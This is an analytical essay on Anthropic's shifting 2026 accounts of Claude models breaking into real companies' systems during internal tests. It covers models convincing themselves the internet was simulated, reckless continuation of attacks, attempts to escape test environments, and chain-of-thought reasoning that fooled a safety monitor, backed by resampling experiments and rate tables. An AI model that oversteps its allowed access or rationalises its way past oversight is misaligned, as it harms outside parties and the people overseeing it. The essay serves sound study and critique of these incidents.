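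Anthropic hedged its account by acknowledging that operational and alignment failures overlap and that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish a trend. It also said it would update the post if any details changed. It conceded that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. It reported that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that a system was real, and that Mythos 5 had recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet before convincing itself that the internet was simulated. A reader could have reached a harsher conclusion than Anthropic's from these facts alone.

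The hedges did not cover the weakest part of the account, which was its description of what the models believed. Anthropic had to infer this from what the models had written, but it presented the inference almost as an observation.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported the next day that Anthropic considered the incidents more operational than alignment-related and that its newest model had stopped, but she did not repeat the warning about drawing conclusions from three cases. She quoted a critic, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. His criticism was compatible with Anthropic's account, since missing monitors are an operational failure.

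### The August revision

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain the incident.

Anthropic revised its diagnosis on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It attributed the July incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, because the models "may have" interpreted evidence of the real internet so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed.

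In the August post, Anthropic also listed what it did not know, such as how far the models had realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. It said it would investigate by resampling the recorded sessions with changes to the evidence. Naming the method before it had an answer made it harder for Anthropic to quietly drop the questions.

Anthropic did less to correct the original July post, which still gave the company's first conclusion after the August revision. The post's only correction notice, dated 3 August, concerned the name of a test in the OpenAI incident.

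### Testing the simulation account

Anthropic published the results on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, it had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which the models often called the internet a simulation. But a model might write this because it believed it or because it needed a reason to continue, and the written reasoning would look much the same in both cases.

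Anthropic's staff showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information that the model had received from its tools during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question of whether it was real in 27%.

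This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fresh copies saw each piece without the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret a realistic detail differently from someone with no such reason, and people who build hacking exercises include realistic details on purpose. A reasonable prior belief could therefore explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would also give the fresh copies the original instructions.

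A reasonable prior is a weaker explanation for how the model's answers changed over time. The staff paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This later fell to about 15% and then almost to zero, even though the model kept receiving evidence that the internet was real. Contrary evidence should weaken a prior belief or, at worst, leave it unchanged. When the software condensed the session's history for the second time, the figure rose to between 30% and 40%, which suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own reasoning and actions was influencing its answers.

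Anthropic's staff used resampling to test whether the supposed belief was driving the behaviour. If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought nothing was real, signs that the target was real should have made it hesitate. The staff added such signs just before the model committed to its plan. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without the signs.

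A defender of the July account could reply that writing "this might be real" is different from believing it. When the staff asked directly about effects on real people or systems, the added signs raised acknowledgement only from 10% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger evidence did change the model's behaviour. After the staff inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

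The model's beliefs therefore did matter, as Anthropic had said in July. But a model that stops only when it is certain that its target is real is reckless, even if its doubts are sincere. Anthropic can conclude that this is an alignment failure without settling what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state weakly suggested that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed in writing, but Anthropic considered the results inconclusive.

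Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it had already started. It stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the staff added a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but it stopped in only 40% when they placed the same reminder three steps earlier. This resembles escalation of commitment in people, though a model may simply be continuing the pattern in its context.

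The simulation account never fitted Opus 4.7 well, as the July post had partly acknowledged. When asked, the model said its target was a real company 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of re-runs in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero. Clearer instructions might have prevented this incident, which supports part of the operational explanation.

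All these re-runs began partway through a session, so some of the misbehaviour may have carried over from what the model had already done. Other AI models graded the results and often simulated the systems' replies. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### Whether the newest model stopped by luck

The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging fact in the July account. Anthropic re-ran the session from the point where the model recognised a real company's name, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

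The recognition still affected the model's behavior. The model never backed off when the staff replaced the company's details with fictional ones, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Without such a statement, evidence that the situation was real seldom stopped it.

The model might eventually have stopped even if its chance of stopping at any one point was low. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if the same mistaken reasoning persisted from one step to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

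Much earlier, the model had also investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Anthropic replayed that investigation and got the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, whereas the model had described only 31% of it that way.

Other results were more favourable. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the research model abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model stopped within four steps every time after its original target went offline. It seems the model had been more willing to stop than its earlier behaviour suggested, but had lacked an easy way to do so.

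Anthropic's suggestion that more advanced models behave better did not hold up consistently. In re-runs from the point where the research model had begun attacking unrelated systems, the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while the much newer Opus 5 almost never did. Claude Mythos 5.1, another later model, held back about 75% of the time. These figures are better evidence of a trend than three unrelated incidents, but they are a poor guide to how the models would behave from the start, because each re-run covered only one step and the models were continuing another model's work.

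### The fourth incident

In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, which was preparing to investigate. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

This incident was a new test of the July explanation, which Anthropic had formed without it. The model never described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never asked whether it had permission. A false belief about the exercise could explain this, but a belief that the internet was fake could not.

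The fourth incident also contained evidence in the model's favour. The model tried to quit as soon as the task became impossible, and seven more times later, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Anthropic considers this incident the least worrying of the four, but has examined it less thoroughly than the others.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search. A method that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

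Anthropic found the missed transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. The Argentine bank's loan officers had likewise begun reporting bad news when a successor was about to take over. The resemblance is limited, since nothing suggests that Anthropic already knew about the January incident, but in both cases the record improved because someone else was about to inspect it.

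### How often the behaviour recurred

To find out how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by breaking the stated limits. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. A separate set of programming tasks measured how often models tried to get out of their test environment. The models appear here roughly from oldest to newest:

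| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasised, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and perhaps slightly worse. With 150 runs, some of that difference could be chance. Comparing the newest models only with the worst one makes progress look steadier than it was. The programming tasks are better evidence of improvement.

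Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 performed worse than its other production models across all the simulations. But in its own figures for the programming tasks, Sonnet 4.6 did worse, at 70% against 59% for Mythos 5. The claim makes the problem look more specific to Mythos 5 than it was, and so less worrying than if several models shared it.

The percentages don't show how often Claude would do such things in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and in these tests it was right. Honest belief and convenient rationalisation would both produce that pattern, so the rates can't show which one explains the real incidents.

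Anthropic's separate test of biased reasoning is more relevant to its April claim about Mythos Preview. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, while earlier models scored between about 4.5 and 5.9. The April claim was right on this measure, but Mythos Preview's immediate successor, Mythos 5, did worse, scoring about 4.

### Why the July account was too mild

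Anthropic's earlier claims may have made the mild account more attractive. A company that had described steady progress on alignment would naturally notice that its newest model had stopped. The main mistakes in July also all favoured the company. It was too confident that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation, gave too much weight to one model's decision to stop, and counted three incidents instead of four. But even without bias, these mistakes were not equally likely to go either way, since a hurried search can easily miss an incident but is unlikely to invent one.

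Anthropic had already warned in its April system card of reckless behaviour and gaps in testing, so it could have called the July incidents an alignment failure without contradicting itself. In September it used those warnings to argue that the incidents were more severe examples of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. That is another reassuring explanation, though the system cards do describe similar behaviour.

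Commercial interest would also have favoured the mild account. Anthropic listed its "operational failure" judgment among the differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's. Nolan noted that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that concern about autonomous agents could threaten those plans.

Anthropic says it hurried to disclose the incidents and relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In September it conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis. It published only six days after finding the incidents, which is consistent with haste. Haste alone would not explain why the account was too mild, but relying on the models' reasoning would, because that reasoning was full of excuses. Even a company with nothing to protect would have produced a mild account by relying on it.

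A test of Anthropic's monitoring software supports this. One monitor, built on another Claude model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought. When Anthropic removed only the chain of thought from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The written reasoning misled the monitor even though it had no earlier public claim to defend. The monitor isn't a perfect stand-in for a disinterested person, since Anthropic chose its instructions and its task was mainly to detect sabotage.

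Anthropic had reasons to be more careful. In the April card, it had described cases in which a model's internal activity indicated deception that its written reasoning left ambiguous. It also knew that errors had exposed some models' chains of thought to the scoring process, which might teach them to hide their reasons. Lack of time explains why Anthropic had not resampled the sessions by 30 July, but not why it didn't state in the post that the models' beliefs were unknown.

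The speed of the revision suggests that any commitment pressure was weak or that the company overcame it. Anthropic changed its diagnosis after 32 days and explicitly withdrew the stronger claim about belief after 41. It also published facts it could have left out. For example, it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, partly because employees found it more usable. Its tests at the time showed this version was slightly less aligned. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

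However, Anthropic revised its account in public and under outside pressure. The UK institute had reported its own incident, and Anthropic expected METR to read the transcripts. A company that wanted to protect its reputation might also have corrected itself before an outsider could. And a quick correction is weak evidence that the original judgment was unbiased, because the company could have been biased for a few weeks and then accepted better evidence.

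The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic relied too much on the models' written reasoning, and haste made this worse. This explains both the mistake and its direction, and the monitor made a similar mistake. Earlier claims or commercial interest may have made Anthropic less inclined to question what it read, but the published record doesn't establish this.

The first account still appeared in at least one place after Anthropic withdrew it. On 10 September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* praised the disclosure as unusually specific, but still described the incidents mainly as a problem with the companies that supply tests. It said the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it", which was close to the claim Anthropic had withdrawn the day before. The article also described the two alignment problems, and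 its emphasis is defensible, since Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic corrected two details of the September account on the day that article came out. The malicious software in one incident had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. Both corrections made the incidents look less serious, but two corrections are too few to mean much. Anthropic dated them and stated what it had got wrong, which it had not done on the July post when its diagnosis changed.

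### METR's inquiry and the missing evidence

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement allowed METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, which both parties could agree to extend.

No METR report on these incidents had turned up by late November. METR's *Updates* page listed none then, but it also omitted METR's August report on OpenAI, so the missing listing is weak evidence that no report had been published. The investigation may simply have been extended.

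METR did publish other work on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Anthropic also let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. If Anthropic did the same with the incident report, outsiders would again have to accept some conclusions without seeing the reasons for them.

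Even a complete report might not explain Anthropic's July account. According to The Decoder's summary, the questions METR proposed in July for such investigations include whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. These questions concern the models, so an investigator would also have to ask what Anthropic's staff thought between 24 and 30 July to find out whether earlier claims influenced the company's interpretation.

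Drafts of the July post would help most, especially if they contained comments on the words "operational failure" and "believed". An objection that the models' reasoning might be unreliable would show that someone had seen the problem in time, and the reply might show whether the company kept the wording because of its earlier claims. The dates when Anthropic first resampled the sessions and when its leaders saw the results would also help, because the published dates show only when the company announced its new view, not when it reached that view.
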